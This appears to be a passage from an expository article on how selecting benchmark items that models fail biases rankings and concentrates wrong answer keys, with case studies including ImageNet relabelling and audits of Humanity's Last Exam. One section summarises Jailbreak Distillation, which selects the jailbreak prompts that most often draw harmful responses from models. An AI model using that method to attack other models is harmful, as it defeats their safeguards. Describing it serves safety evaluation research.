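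The overall scores are harder to interpret. Kazemi and colleagues use a harmonic mean, which gives heavy weight to a model's worst tasks. They first add 1 to each task score, because a harmonic mean is undefined if any score is zero. The table compares the harmonic mean with the ordinary average of the same task scores.

| Model, early 2025 | Harmonic mean, % | Ordinary average, % |
|---|---|---|
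| o3-mini (high) | 44.8 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9.8 | 24 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 6.8 | 35 |
| GPT-4o | 6.0 | 23 |

DeepSeek R1 ranks below Gemini 2.0 Flash on the harmonic mean but well above it on the other measure. R1 scored zero on two of the 23 tasks, which limits its harmonic mean to 11.5%. Kazemi and colleagues found that models with very low scores had mostly run out of room for their answer and begun producing meaningless text, so some of the difficulty came from the length of the problems.

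The reference model from the Gemini Thinking series had a harmonic mean of 20.2%, higher than every other model in the table except o3-mini. The selection may still have lowered its score, but measuring by how much would require a version of the tasks that the reference models had not influenced. This is why Kazemi and colleagues warn that comparing reference models with others may be unfair.

The first published scores for Humanity's Last Exam cover four of the filter models and four models not used in the filtering. Phan and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini only on the text-only questions, about 86% of the exam, because neither model could process images. The fairest comparison therefore uses only those questions.

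| Model, early 2025 | Filter model? | All text-only, % | Maths, % | Humanities, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.3 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6 | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| o1 | Yes | 7.8 | 7.4 | 8.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6 | 8.1 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | 8.5 | 9.1 | 10.4 |
| o3-mini (high) | No | 13.4 | 18.6 | 5.2 |

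The last four models reason at length before answering, so comparing them with each other makes sense. The gap between o1 and DeepSeek-R1 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.8 points, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored lower than o1. Among the first four, Grok 2 scored within the range of the filter models. The exam was also hard for models that were not used to select its questions.

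The one large gap is between o3-mini and o1, and it comes almost entirely from maths and physics. On the exam's maths questions, o3-mini scored two and a half times as high as o1. But Kazemi and colleagues report similar scores for the two models on another maths test, the AIME (87.3% for o3-mini and 83.3% for o1).

The filter may have removed maths questions that o1 could solve and kept ones that o3-mini could solve. Or o3-mini may have been much better at problems harder than the AIME, on which both models already scored close to the maximum. Testing both models on unfiltered questions from the same writers would help decide between these explanations.

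### Using several filter models

Adding filter models from different families should reduce the bias against each of them. In the example with models A, B and C, suppose the builder has five filter models from five families, picks one at random for each item, and keeps the item if that model fails. Each filter model would then score 71.5% on the selected items, compared with 72.5% for a model from a sixth family, so the disadvantage falls from 5 points to 1. Adding filter models does not remove the effect of weaknesses that all the models share, or of any wrong answer keys.

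Phang and colleagues proposed combining filters in a similar way but did not test this. They expected it to make AFLite need much more computation, and doubted that it would stop the algorithm from favouring items with low human agreement.

ArenaBencher also uses several scoring models, but the fairness score that Liu and colleagues report depends only on how evenly the models fail. A low score can mean that one model fails far more than the others, but it can also mean that one model is better than the others. If five models each fail 40 of 100 items, fairness is 91.7% whether a sixth model fails 70 or 10.

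The fairness score can even rise because the selection is biased. If the builder rewrites the items until the best model also fails 40 of them, fairness rises to 100% because the rewriting has erased that model's real lead. Something similar may have happened on CommonsenseQA, where ArenaBencher's fairness score rose while the leading Qwen model lost first place.

Testing held-out models is more informative. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) did this in *Jailbreak Distillation* for a safety benchmark of prompts that try to get a harmful response from a model. They generated a large pool of prompts with the help of four small open-weight models, then selected the 500 prompts that worked on the largest number of those models. On ten held-out models, the selected prompts succeeded 81.8% of the time on average, compared with 53.1% for a random sample from the same pool.

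This is stronger evidence than the scores on BIG-Bench Extra Hard or Humanity's Last Exam because the random sample shows how much of the difficulty came from selection and how much was already in the pool. In a wider test on 13 held-out models, including larger, newer and specialised ones, the prompts worked more than 60% of the time on every model. On ten of them, the success rate was higher than the average for the filter models.

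Selection also made the models harder to tell apart, because prompts that work on nearly every model do little to show which is safer. With random prompts, Zhang and colleagues found that 39 of 45 pairs of models had 95% confidence intervals that did not overlap. With the selected prompts, the number fell to 32. A less strict rule, which took the best prompts for each type of harmful request in turn, separated 38 pairs, and its prompts still had a success rate of 73.3%.

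To test for family bias, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark without the Llama filters and then without the Gemma filter, and compared the results for two held-out models from each family. All four success rates fell, by 0.2 to 1.6 points, and one model moved one place in the ranking. They conclude that there is no evidence of significant bias.

That conclusion fits their data, but the test could easily have missed a moderate bias. With 500 prompts, a success rate of 90% has a standard error of 1.3 points. Three of the four models also already had rates above 90%, so the related filters could not have raised them much.

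The rankings were fairly stable too. Removing one family of filter models reversed the order of two or three of the 45 pairs of models. Rebuilding the benchmark with none of the original prompts reversed four.

### Leaving out one filter at a time

In *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check on multiple-choice questions about everyday life in Taiwan. They started with 2,665 questions and kept the 1,696 that at least one of seven open-weight models got wrong. They then repeated the selection with six of the models at a time and looked at how the seventh did. The table shows the six models for which they give results.

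| Model | All questions, % | Selected by the other six, % | Selected by all seven, % | Questions only this model failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large-675B | 83.9 | 75.4 | 74.6 | 17 |
| gemma-4-31B | 73.9 | 61.3 | 59.0 | 63 |
| Nemotron-Super-120B | 70.9 | 56.1 | 54.3 | 53 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 70.1 | 56.3 | 53.1 | 97 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 69.3 | 54.2 | 51.8 | 74 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.2 | 52.9 | 46.9 | 191 |

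Every model scored lower on questions selected by the other six, so the selected questions were also harder for a model that had not helped choose them. Llama, for instance, answered more than 80% of the discarded questions correctly, compared with 53% of those the other six kept.

The difference between the third and fourth columns is how much a model's score drops because it is a filter model. Under this selection rule, adding a model to the filter can only add questions that the model alone got wrong, and it scores zero on those. Llama, the weakest model in the table, added 191 such questions and had the largest drop, 6 points. Mistral added 17 and lost less than 1 point.

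Some of this penalty is due to chance. The scores match what one would get by using the same responses for both selection and scoring, so a question that Llama missed through bad luck counts against it. Llama would probably regain part of the 6 points if it answered the questions again.

Huang and colleagues instead compare each held-out model with the average of the six filter models and find a gap of no more than 3 points for models of middling ability. That gap reflects both differences in ability and the effect of selection, whereas the table compares each model with itself.

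They also report that the held-out scores preserve the ranking from the full set. This is true except that Nemotron and Gemma-3 changed places, by 0.2 points, far less than the margin of error.

Another check used Qwen3.8-27B, which had no part in the selection. It scored 72.0% on the full set, just below gemma-4-31B's 73.9%, and both models scored 59.0% on the selected questions. Huang and colleagues count the tie as a preserved ranking. But gemma-4-31B had helped select those questions, so a penalty for filter models could also explain why it lost its small lead. The 2-point gap is within the margin of error, so the result fits either interpretation.

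### How much rankings change

A mild filter can leave the overall ranking almost unchanged. *MMGist* ran 12 models from five companies on questions with images and removed the questions that the models answered correctly more than 90% of the time on average. It also removed questions that models could answer without the image and questions with confirmed defects. Average scores fell by about 20%, but the rankings of 27 models before and after filtering had a Spearman correlation of 0.98.

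A correlation that high still allows some movement. Spearman's formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the number of places a model moves and n is the number of models. With 27 models and ρ = 0.98, the squared moves add up to about 65. This would happen if a typical model moved between one and two places. A wide range of ability also makes a high correlation easier to reach, and these models scored between 23% and 68% on the filtered test. Huang and colleagues saw this effect when they compared two tests of knowledge about Taiwan. The correlation was 0.97 over 107 models but 0.89 over the top twenty.

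The 27 models are also a limited test of bias against particular families, because 18 of them come from the same five companies as the filter models.

Rankings change more when a builder keeps fewer items. *Benchmark^2* (2026) selected items that separate models well and on which stronger models seldom lose to weaker ones. Kendall's τ, which measures how many pairs of models keep their order, was 0.93 with 35% of the items and 0.88 with 10%, meaning that about 4% and 6% of pairs reversed. Some of this stability comes from the selection rule, which favours items that agree with the existing ranking, whereas a rule that keeps the items models fail does not.

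Even without any selection, the order of neighbouring models can depend on very few items. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) varied the harness (the software and settings used to run a test and read the answers) and compared 11 pairs of neighbouring models on the items where each model's result stayed the same under every setting. Five pairs had identical results on all of these items, four differed on exactly one, and the other two had differences that cancelled out. The ranking within each pair therefore depended almost entirely on items whose results changed with the settings.

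Larger leads were much more secure. Two models between them took first place in 24 of the 26 configurations, with median leads of 181.5 and 98.5 items out of 3,679. Two other models each came first in one configuration, by 1 item and 3 items. *There Is No Neutral Harness* also reports that shortened benchmarks keep the unstable items. A builder who selects hard items should therefore expect close rankings to be at least as fragile as before.

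*Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) found that a fixed subset of items ranked models less reliably when those models differed from the ones used to choose the subset. A subset chosen with last year's models may therefore rank a new family of models poorly, even if it still ranks the old ones well.

### How long the difficulty lasts

A benchmark can be hard for every model available when it is built but easy for the next generation. On 24 August 2026, Huang and colleagues fixed their seven filter models, whose published scores ranged from 46.9% to 74.6%. By 14 October, they had scores for 108 models. Twenty-two of these scored above 74.6%, and the best, one of Google's Gemini models, scored 91.6%.

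The scores of the newer models still differed widely, so the questions remained useful for ranking, but the original range no longer described the leading models. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend that builders publish the selection date and the names of the filter models. They also released the difficulty of each question, so others can select a new set with stronger filter models without writing new questions.

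## How selection collects wrong answer keys

A filter that keeps the items models fail keeps most items with wrong answer keys while discarding most of those with correct keys. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) calls the resulting rise in the share of wrong keys "error enrichment".

### Counting the wrong keys that survive

Suppose a pool has N items and a share π of them have wrong keys. If a fraction c of the wrongly keyed items survive the filter, πcN of them remain. If a fraction f of all items survive, the selected set has fN items. Dividing the first number by the second gives the share of wrong keys among the survivors:

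θ = πc/f.

This share is higher than π whenever c is larger than f, that is, whenever wrongly keyed items survive more often than items in general.

In a hypothetical pool of 10,000 items, 5% have wrong keys. A filter model fails 95% of the wrongly keyed items and matches the wrong key on the other 5%. It also fails 20% of the correctly keyed items. Keeping only the items this model fails leaves 23.75% of the pool, so θ, the share of kept items with wrong keys, is 0.05 × 0.95/0.2375, or 20%. The table shows what happens if the builder requires more models to fail each item, assuming each model has the same failure rates and fails independently of the others.

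| Filter models that must all fail | Wrongly keyed items left | Sound items left | Share with wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 9,500 | 5% |
| One | 475 | 1,900 | 20% |
| Two | 451 | 380 | 54% |
| Three | 429 | 76 | 85% |

Each filter multiplies the ratio of wrongly keyed to sound items by 0.95/0.20, or 4.75. A stronger filter model raises the ratio faster because it fails fewer sound items. If a model failed only 5% of them, one pass would leave 475 items of each kind, so half of the selected set would have wrong keys.

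A builder seldom knows c, but it can't be more than 1, so θ can't be more than π/f. Calculating this limit takes only a rough error rate for the pool and a count of the survivors. If 1% of the keys in a pool are wrong and the filter keeps half of the items, at most 2% of the survivors have wrong keys. If the filter keeps 5%, as the one for KMMMU did, the limit is 20%.

### Why the share rises more slowly in practice

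Real filter models don't fail independently. A sound item that one model fails is usually harder than average, so the next model is also likely to fail it. Suppose the second model in the example fails 60% of the sound items kept by the first filter, and the third fails 80% of those that remain. The second filter then leaves 1,140 sound items instead of 380, and the third leaves 912 instead of 76. The share of wrong keys is 28% after two filters and 32% after three.

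Sound items that no current model can solve stay in the set no matter how many filters the builder adds, which limits the share of wrongly keyed items. Filters also remove some wrongly keyed items, because a model may match the wrong key by sharing the writer's misconception or by guessing on a multiple-choice question.

### Measuring enrichment on ImageNet

Measuring error enrichment requires knowing which keys are wrong in the whole pool, including the items the filter discarded. Guo, a researcher at Meta, used the ImageNet validation set, which has 50,000 photographs in 1,000 classes. Two teams had already relabelled it by hand. For ReaL, raters accepted or rejected classes that models had proposed, and for the later ReImageNet, annotators drew a box around every noticeable object.

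A label counts as wrong if the image contains no object of that class. ReImageNet puts 11.1% of the original labels in this category, and ReaL puts 15.7% there. The two relabellings agree on only 86% of images about whether the original label is right, so Guo reports results under both. The figures below use ReImageNet except where ReaL is named.

Guo ran 103 publicly available classifiers and used 66 of them, all trained on ImageNet's labels, to build 482 screens. A screen is a selection rule, such as "these ten models must all fail". Some screens required more models to fail. Others gave each model several differently cropped views of the image, which is like allowing several attempts at a question.

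A single ResNet-50 classifier failed about a quarter of the images, and 28% of those had wrong labels. All 66 classifiers failed the same 1,892 images. Annotators had reached a decision on 1,833 of these, and 61% of those had wrong labels (69% according to ReaL).

These counts also show that the classifiers' failures were strongly correlated. ResNet-50 failed on 59% of the wrongly labelled images and 19% of the correctly labelled ones. Three independent filters with those rates would have produced a set with 78% wrong labels, whereas filtering with 66 real classifiers produced one with 61%.

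Only 11% of the 1,833 images were the kind a benchmark builder would want, with a correct label, a single object, and no classifier naming any class present in the image. About a quarter had a correct label but showed several labelled objects, so a classifier could name something that was in the image and still be marked wrong.

Retesting the classifiers would not have exposed the wrong labels, because a model that answers correctly keeps failing an item whose label is wrong. When Guo gave the classifiers eight new views of each surviving image, they predicted the original label only 0.7% of the time.

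Researchers often find label errors by looking for items whose labels get low probability from the models. Guo ranked the images by the classifiers' average confidence in the label and took the lowest-ranked ones, matching the number the strictest screen had kept. Of these, 58% had wrong labels, compared with 61% for the screen, and the two sets had 77% of their images in common. A strict failure filter thus picks mostly the same images as an error detector, but the benchmark builder keeps them as test items.

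### The fitted curve

Guo fitted a power law that relates the fraction of wrongly labelled images that survive to the fraction of all images that survive:

log c = a + β log f.

Putting this into θ = πc/f gives θ = π eᵃ f^(β − 1). The best single fit to 462 of the 482 screens has a = 0.259 and β = 0.528, so θ is roughly 1.3 × π × f^(−0.47). Each time the fraction of survivors halves, the share of wrong labels grows by a factor of about 1.4. The formula gives a wrong-label share of 28% for the ResNet-50 screen, which matches the measurement, and 67% for the strictest screen, where the true share was 61%. Its average error over the 462 screens is 1.4 percentage points.

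The growth in wrong labels also depends on how the builder makes the filter stricter. For each halving, the share of wrong labels grew by a factor of 1.34 when the screen added models and 1.49 when it added views for the same model. The factor was only 1.24 for the other 20 screens, which tried up to 324 zoomed crops of each image. Zooming in also led models to match the label on some wrongly labelled images, presumably because some crops happened to frame an object that resembled the label.

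The curve is practical because a builder can count the survivors without knowing which keys are wrong. It worked well for new classifiers on the same photographs. Guo tested it on screens built from 22 models trained on images with captions and 14 models pretrained on very large image collections. The average error was 2.4 points for each group.

Other cases were less predictable. The first three rows of the next table apply the selection rules of published benchmarks to ImageNet's validation images, whose correct labels are known. These rows don't measure errors in the benchmarks themselves, which contain other images, and some of which were also checked by hand. The predictions come from curves fitted separately to each type of screen.

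| Selection rule | Wrong labels predicted | Wrong labels found |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-D: four models fail | 41.5% | 41.4% |
| ImageNet-Hard: one model fails on all 324 crops | 47.3% | 53.6% |
| ImageNet-A: one model fails, choosing among 200 classes | 60.4% | 24.1% |
| All 66 classifiers fail, on new photographs (ImageNet-V2) | 45.7% | 66.7% |

The prediction for ImageNet-A's rule was far too high because the model could only choose among 200 classes. When Guo allowed all 1,000, the rule kept 6.9% of the images, and 28% of those had wrong labels. With 200 classes, it kept only 2.3%, and a similar share of those, 24%, had wrong labels. The restriction prevented many confusions with the other 800 classes for both correctly and wrongly labelled images, so the filter kept fewer images without becoming more selective for errors. A text benchmark that gives models a short list of options might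 behave similarly, although the study doesn't test this.

On ImageNet-V2, a replication of the ImageNet validation set with new photographs, the curve was accurate for the mildest screen and much too low for the strictest. The same happened on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Only 0.8% of its test labels disagree with the most common human answer, but the strictest screens built from the most accurate group of classifiers kept between 13 and 36 of the 10,000 images, and about half of those had wrong labels.

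CIFAR-10 is a saturated test, and the best of these classifiers missed only 0.8% of it. When models fail almost no sound items, most of the items they do fail may have wrong answer keys, as in the example of a filter that fails only 5% of sound items. Anyone trying to revive a saturated benchmark faces this problem even if very few of the original keys are wrong, because those few can make up much of the new set when the filter keeps only a tiny part of the original.

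Guo also applied the curve to VQA v2, a set of questions about pictures with ten human answers each. The official answer was disputed, meaning that fewer than half of the ten people gave it, for 19% of all questions and 66% of the questions that six models all failed. The curve was off by only 1.6 points on average over 27 screens. One question that survived screening asks what a man is doing, and two of the ten people gave its official answer, "dissecting worm".

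A disputed answer isn't necessarily wrong, so VQA v2 is stronger evidence that selection collects ambiguous questions than that it collects errors. The same limitation applies to the fall in annotator agreement that Phang and colleagues found after running AFLite on SNLI. None of this evidence measures how much selection raises the share of wrong answer keys among expert-level text questions, whose pools nobody has checked in full.

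### Selected benchmarks with few wrong keys

Some selected benchmarks show no increase in the share of wrong labels. One volunteer labelled 200 pictures from ImageNet-A for Guo without seeing any model's answers. Of the 140 pictures that the volunteer could decide on, 10% had wrong labels (95% confidence interval 5% to 16%). The rate of wrong labels is 11.1% across ImageNet and 6.5% in the 200 classes that ImageNet-A uses.

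The filter alone can hardly explain such a low figure, since the same rule raised the rate from 6.5% to 24% on ImageNet's validation images. A likely reason is that Hendrycks and colleagues picked out clear pictures by hand after filtering. But the check was small, and the volunteer marked 60 of the pictures as unclear. Depending on how many of those were labeled correctly, the true rate could be from 7% to 37%. Hendrycks and colleagues also started from web pictures, and nobody knows what share of them had wrong labels.

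AdVQA is a set of questions that people wrote about pictures in order to fool a model. Guo expected AdVQA to have more disputed answers than VQA v2, but it had fewer, 10.5% compared with 19.2%. At least two other people had checked each AdVQA question, and it was kept only if two agreed that it was valid. This check probably removed many ambiguous questions, which may explain the lower rate. However, Guo proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and the two datasets also differ in their pictures and question writers.

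In both cases people checked the items the filter had kept, so the formula for θ describes the set only before that check. A good check can bring the share of wrong keys back down, but it has to remove many of them.

Guo also tested whether any hard images remain after the mislabelled ones are removed. Of the validation images, 5,735 were each misclassified by at least 50 of the 66 classifiers, and 42% of these had wrong labels. The 36 classifiers that took no part in the filtering averaged 22% accuracy on these images, compared with 79% on the full validation set. The same classifiers averaged 44% on the 444 of these images that both relabellings confirmed as correctly labelled pictures of a single object.

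The selected images were therefore much harder than usual, though not as hard as the first score suggested. Wrong labels don't account for the whole gap between 22% and 44%, because the verified set also leaves out scenes with several objects.

Fewer than 8% of the images passed verification. Of the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers failed, only 41 passed. The 36 held-out classifiers scored 7% on the 1,892 images and 25% on the 41. A builder who plans to verify the items left after filtering may therefore get more usable items by starting with a milder filter.

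### How corrected labels change scores and rankings

ImageNet-Hard removed 2,280 images with debatable labels and estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were still wrong. About half of the benchmark's images come from ImageNet, so Guo could compare their labels with ReImageNet's annotations. Of 5,464 such images, 32% had no correct label among the answers that the benchmark accepts, so a model that classified them correctly would be marked wrong.

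The effect on scores depends on whether the old labels still count. Accepting the corrected classes in addition to the original label raises the best model's accuracy from 62.5% to 70.5%. This is too generous, because the model still gets credit for matching wrong labels. Guo therefore also scored the models against the corrected classes alone, on the 4,767 images that contain any ImageNet class. The best model's accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%, a change that could be due to chance.

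The second correction barely changed the total score but changed many individual results. The model gained credit on 26% of the images originally marked wrong and lost credit on 13% of those originally marked right, where it had named an object that wasn't in the picture. The overall score can therefore stay stable even when many labels are wrong.

Although a third of the labels were wrong, correcting them changed the rankings little. With the stricter scoring, Kendall's τ between the original and corrected rankings of the 103 models was 0.93, so about 3.5% of the pairs changed order. No model in the top ten moved more than two places. The classifier used to filter ImageNet-Hard ranked last on the original labels and rose only to 101st under the more generous correction, so wrong labels were not the main reason for its low rank.

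The models' order is less stable on small sets. On the images that at least 50 classifiers failed, removing the unverified images moved some of the 36 held-out models by up to eight places (τ = 0.85). On the images that all 66 failed, τ was 0.72 and the largest move was 13 places. But with only 41 verified images, a score has a standard error of about 7 points, so chance alone would produce much of that reshuffling.

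### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam combined a strict filter with a quick review, which made a high error rate likely. At least four groups have since checked its answers.

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, found that 29% (± 3.7 points) of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam directly conflicted with peer-reviewed publications. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse combined human review with AI-assisted analysis and released a smaller set of vetted questions.

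One question FutureHouse criticised was which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The listed answer was oganesson, an artificial element. Laboratories have made only five atoms of it, chemists expect it to be a solid, and published figures for the Earth's noble gases do not include it. FutureHouse believed that the incentive to write questions that models fail had led to trick questions that also confused writers and reviewers.

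The exam's organisers reported lower rates. Phan and colleagues put expert disagreement at 15.4% for the whole exam. After FutureHouse published its result, they had experts review a set of biology, chemistry and health questions and found disagreement on about 18% of them. The figure for this set rose to 25% if a single dissenting expert was enough to flag a question.

The largest audit came from Alibaba. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, sorted all 2,500 questions into 668 that were sound as published, 1,143 that they revised and 689 whose validity they could not settle. They worked in two stages:

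1. Outside experts judged each question, answer and solution separately. Several language models attempted the question eight times, which drew attention to answers that the models consistently disputed. Internal reviewers then accepted a question as sound only if they had positive evidence that both the question and the answer were correct.
2. Two independent teams of experts proposed repairs to the faulty questions, and language models suggested others. Internal experts chose or combined these into a final version that kept the original purpose of the question.

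Some of the 1,143 revised questions had only a flawed solution, which doesn't affect a model's score, and some had errors of notation rather than wrong answers. The share of faulty answers that were incorrect, and not just faulty in some other way, ranged from 71% in chemistry to 97% in biology and medicine.

One revised question concerned speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each word. The question was what fraction of words the second model accepts if both models are the same. The published answer was "less than 1", because graphics processors round slightly differently during drafting and checking. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which follows from the theory. Since the rounding differences are real, another reviewer might have called the question ambiguous and left the answer unchanged.

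Zhai and colleagues then tested models on the text-only questions before and after revision, with five attempts at each question. The last two columns cover only items where they had changed the question or the answer.

| Model | Whole exam, original → revised, % | Changed questions, original → revised, % |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 → 48.2 | 19.0 → 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 → 46.8 | 20.0 → 50.2 |
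| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 → 43.3 | 14.4 → 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 → 38.8 | 14.2 → 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0 → 38.2 | 14.2 → 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 → 36.4 | 7.9 → 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9 → 29.0 | 8.3 → 43.1 |

The abstract gives an average gain of 7 to 10 points on the whole exam, and these figures range from 7.8 to 11.5. The revision separated two models that had been tied but otherwise left the order unchanged. As with ImageNet-Hard, correcting the answers changed the ranking much less than one would expect from the number of errors.

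The gap between the models' confidence and their accuracy also shrank considerably on the changed questions. For GPT-5.2, it fell from 63 to 28 on the exam's scale. Some of the apparent overconfidence came from correct answers that were marked wrong because of errors in the key.

The two sets of gains also give a rough estimate of how many questions had faults that affected scoring. GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the changed questions and 10 on the whole exam. If its results on the other questions stayed the same, the changed questions make up about 26% of the total. The same calculation for the other models gives 24% to 29%. These estimates are far below the 46% of questions that Zhai and colleagues revised in some way.

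Every model in the table scored higher on the corrected questions than on the revised exam as a whole, as we would expect if the filter had favored questions with wrong answer keys. A question that passed the filter only because its key was wrong may not be especially hard, and the 2024 filter models might have been marked correct on some of these questions if the keys had been right. Correcting a key after selection can therefore leave an easy question in a benchmark meant to be hard.

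There are other explanations. Language models were used in the repairs, so experts may have favored answers that models tend to give. The rest of the exam also includes the 689 unsettled questions, and any wrong keys among them would lower its scores.

The fourth check was a by-product of a study on whether language models can find mistakes in each other's reasoning. For *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) needed physics questions with reliable answers. They started with 228 from the exam and kept 99 that had no image, required an exact answer and involved several steps of reasoning. In 16 of these, the reference answer was incorrect or physically impossible.

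They also found faults that a check of the answer alone might miss. One question about metal fatigue required assuming a maximum number of load cycles. The key was based on 10 million, but 1 million is an equally standard choice, so a model that chose it would be marked wrong even if its reasoning was sound. In three questions about invented universes, the rules were too loose to give a unique answer.

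### Why the audits disagree

| Audit | Questions | What counted as a fault | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Text-only chemistry and biology | The answer conflicts with published research | 29% |
| Phan and colleagues | The exam as a whole | Experts disagree with the answer | 15.4% |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | Experts disagree with the answer | 18%, or 25% if one dissenter is enough |
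| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | The question, answer or solution needs revision | 46%, with another 28% unsettled |
| Yeadon and colleagues | 99 physics questions | The answer is incorrect or physically impossible | 16% |

Much of the disagreement comes from how the audits define a fault. Zhai and colleagues counted flaws in solutions and notation, which the other audits mostly ignored. They also required positive evidence to accept a question, so questions that nobody could verify went into the unsettled group. A large part of that group comes from subjects such as engineering and the humanities, where they found correctness hard to establish.

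The number of experts who must object also affects how many answers are flagged. Suppose three experts check a correct answer and each has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting it. Requiring one objection will flag 14% of correct answers, while requiring two will flag less than 1%. But requiring two can also miss a real error that only one of the experts knows enough to notice. The organisers' figures of 18% and 25% for the same questions show how large this effect can be, and the higher figure is close to FutureHouse's 29%.

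The share of wrong answers also differs by subject. Among the biology and medicine questions that did not pass as sound in their first stage, Zhai and colleagues judged 38% of the answers invalid. If these subjects had the same proportion of sound questions as the exam overall, about 28% of all their answers would be invalid, which is close to FutureHouse's figure. In physics, Zhai and colleagues left most answers unsettled, so their results can't be used to check the 16% that Yeadon and colleagues found. That 16% is based on only 99 questions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 25%. It also applies only to a hand-picked set that excluded factual recall questions.

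None of the four groups was entirely disinterested. FutureHouse develops tools for the kind of literature search it used in the audit. Phan and colleagues assessed their own exam. Alibaba makes the Qwen models, one of which appears in the table of scores, although its gain was similar to the others'. Yeadon is listed as a contributor to the exam, but the physics team needed correct answers for its experiment. All four groups found error rates too high to ignore when comparing models that score within a few points of each other.

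### Why the audits can't measure the effect of selection

These audits estimate θ, the share of wrong keys in the finished exam. Measuring how much selection contributed also requires π, the share among all submitted questions, but nobody has published an audit of the rejected submissions.

The organisers' counts and the audits don't establish how much selection raised the share of wrong answer keys. About 13,000 of the 70,000 logged attempts got past the filter models, so f was roughly 19%. Suppose 18% of those 13,000 had wrong keys. If every wrongly keyed submission passed the filter, the original share was only 0.18 × 0.19, or about 3%, and selection multiplied it more than fivefold. If wrongly keyed submissions passed at the same rate as the rest, the original share was already 18%, and selection added nothing.

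This calculation still simplifies what happened. Some of the 70,000 attempts were probably new versions of the same question, so we don't know what share of distinct questions passed. Experts then cut the 13,000 questions to 2,500, which may have lowered the share with wrong answer keys, or raised it if the reviewers were drawn to surprising answers.

The organisers could narrow the range by having experts check a random sample of the rejected submissions. Comparing these with the questions that passed would show how strongly the filter favoured wrong keys. The comparison would not isolate errors that writers introduced while reworking a question until the models failed, because the rejected submissions were also written to make the models fail. Measuring those errors would require questions that similar experts had written without a filter to beat.

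## How items become fitted to the judge model

A judge model's mistakes affect a benchmark differently depending on whether the judge checks the items, grades the responses or is itself being tested.

### How invalid items get past a verifying judge

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 items. Of these, 800 are valid, and 200 are invalid because the answer key is wrong or the question has no single answer. A verifying judge admits 95% of the valid items and 20% of the invalid ones. Of the admitted items, the filter models fail 25% of the valid ones and 90% of the invalid ones, and the builder keeps the items they fail.

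These survivors go into the generator's prompt as examples, as in ArenaBencher, and the generator copies features of the faulty ones. In a later round, 30% of its proposals are invalid instead of 20%.

| Items left | First round: valid | Invalid | Share invalid | Later round: valid | Invalid | Share invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the generator | 800 | 200 | 20% | 700 | 300 | 30% |
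| Admitted by the judge | 760 | 40 | 5% | 665 | 60 | 8% |
| Failed by the filter models | 190 | 36 | 16% | 166 | 54 | 25% |

The judge cuts the ratio of invalid to valid items by a factor of 4.75, but the filter then raises it by a factor of 3.6, which undoes most of the reduction. If the filter models were stronger and failed only 10% of the valid items, 32% of the first-round survivors would be invalid, a higher share than before the judge's check.

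The filter models still fail 25% of the valid items in the later round, so those items are no harder. But the models' accuracy on all admitted items falls from 72% to 70% because more of those items are invalid. A builder who watches only accuracy would think the generator had learned to write harder questions.

The example assumes that the judge stays equally accurate across rounds. But every survivor has passed the judge, so the generator may also learn which kinds of invalid items the judge accepts. If the judge accepted 40% of the invalid items in the later round, 39% of the survivors would be invalid.

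Human annotators found that 24% of the questions left in *DRBENCHER* after verification and filtering were invalid. One model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote and verified the questions and filtered out those it could answer from memory or with tools. The strongest frontier model scored 20%, although it identified the unnamed place or company 86% of the time. Invalid questions can explain at most 24 of the 80 points it lost, so most of the difficulty was real. The annotators did not rate the questions the filter removed, so their figures don't show whether filtering raised the share of invalid ones.

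Using one model for all these roles adds a risk that the example leaves out. If the model misreads a fact while writing a question, it may misread it again while checking the question. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports a related bias in models that check solutions to problems, which tend to accept wrong solutions that resemble their own reasoning.

### Judges that verify by solving

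A builder can have the judge solve each item without seeing the answer key, and keep the item if the judge's answer matches the key. Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* to make training problems in theoretical physics. Gemini models wrote the problems and solutions, and Gemini and GPT-5 graded their quality. GPT-5 then attempted the problems that had passed, with one attempt at each Easy or Medium problem and three at each Hard one. The researchers dropped every problem it failed to solve.

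| Problems left | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 1,452 | 1,650 | 1,500 |
| Passed the quality grading | 1,350 | 1,441 | 908 |
| Also solved by GPT-5 | 1,106 | 1,092 | 631 |

The answers are Python functions, and a program compares their output with the reference solution's output, usually on about five sets of inputs. GPT-5 is very unlikely to match a wrong reference solution by luck, but it could make the same mistake as the Gemini model that wrote the solution. Woodward and colleagues assume such shared mistakes are rare.

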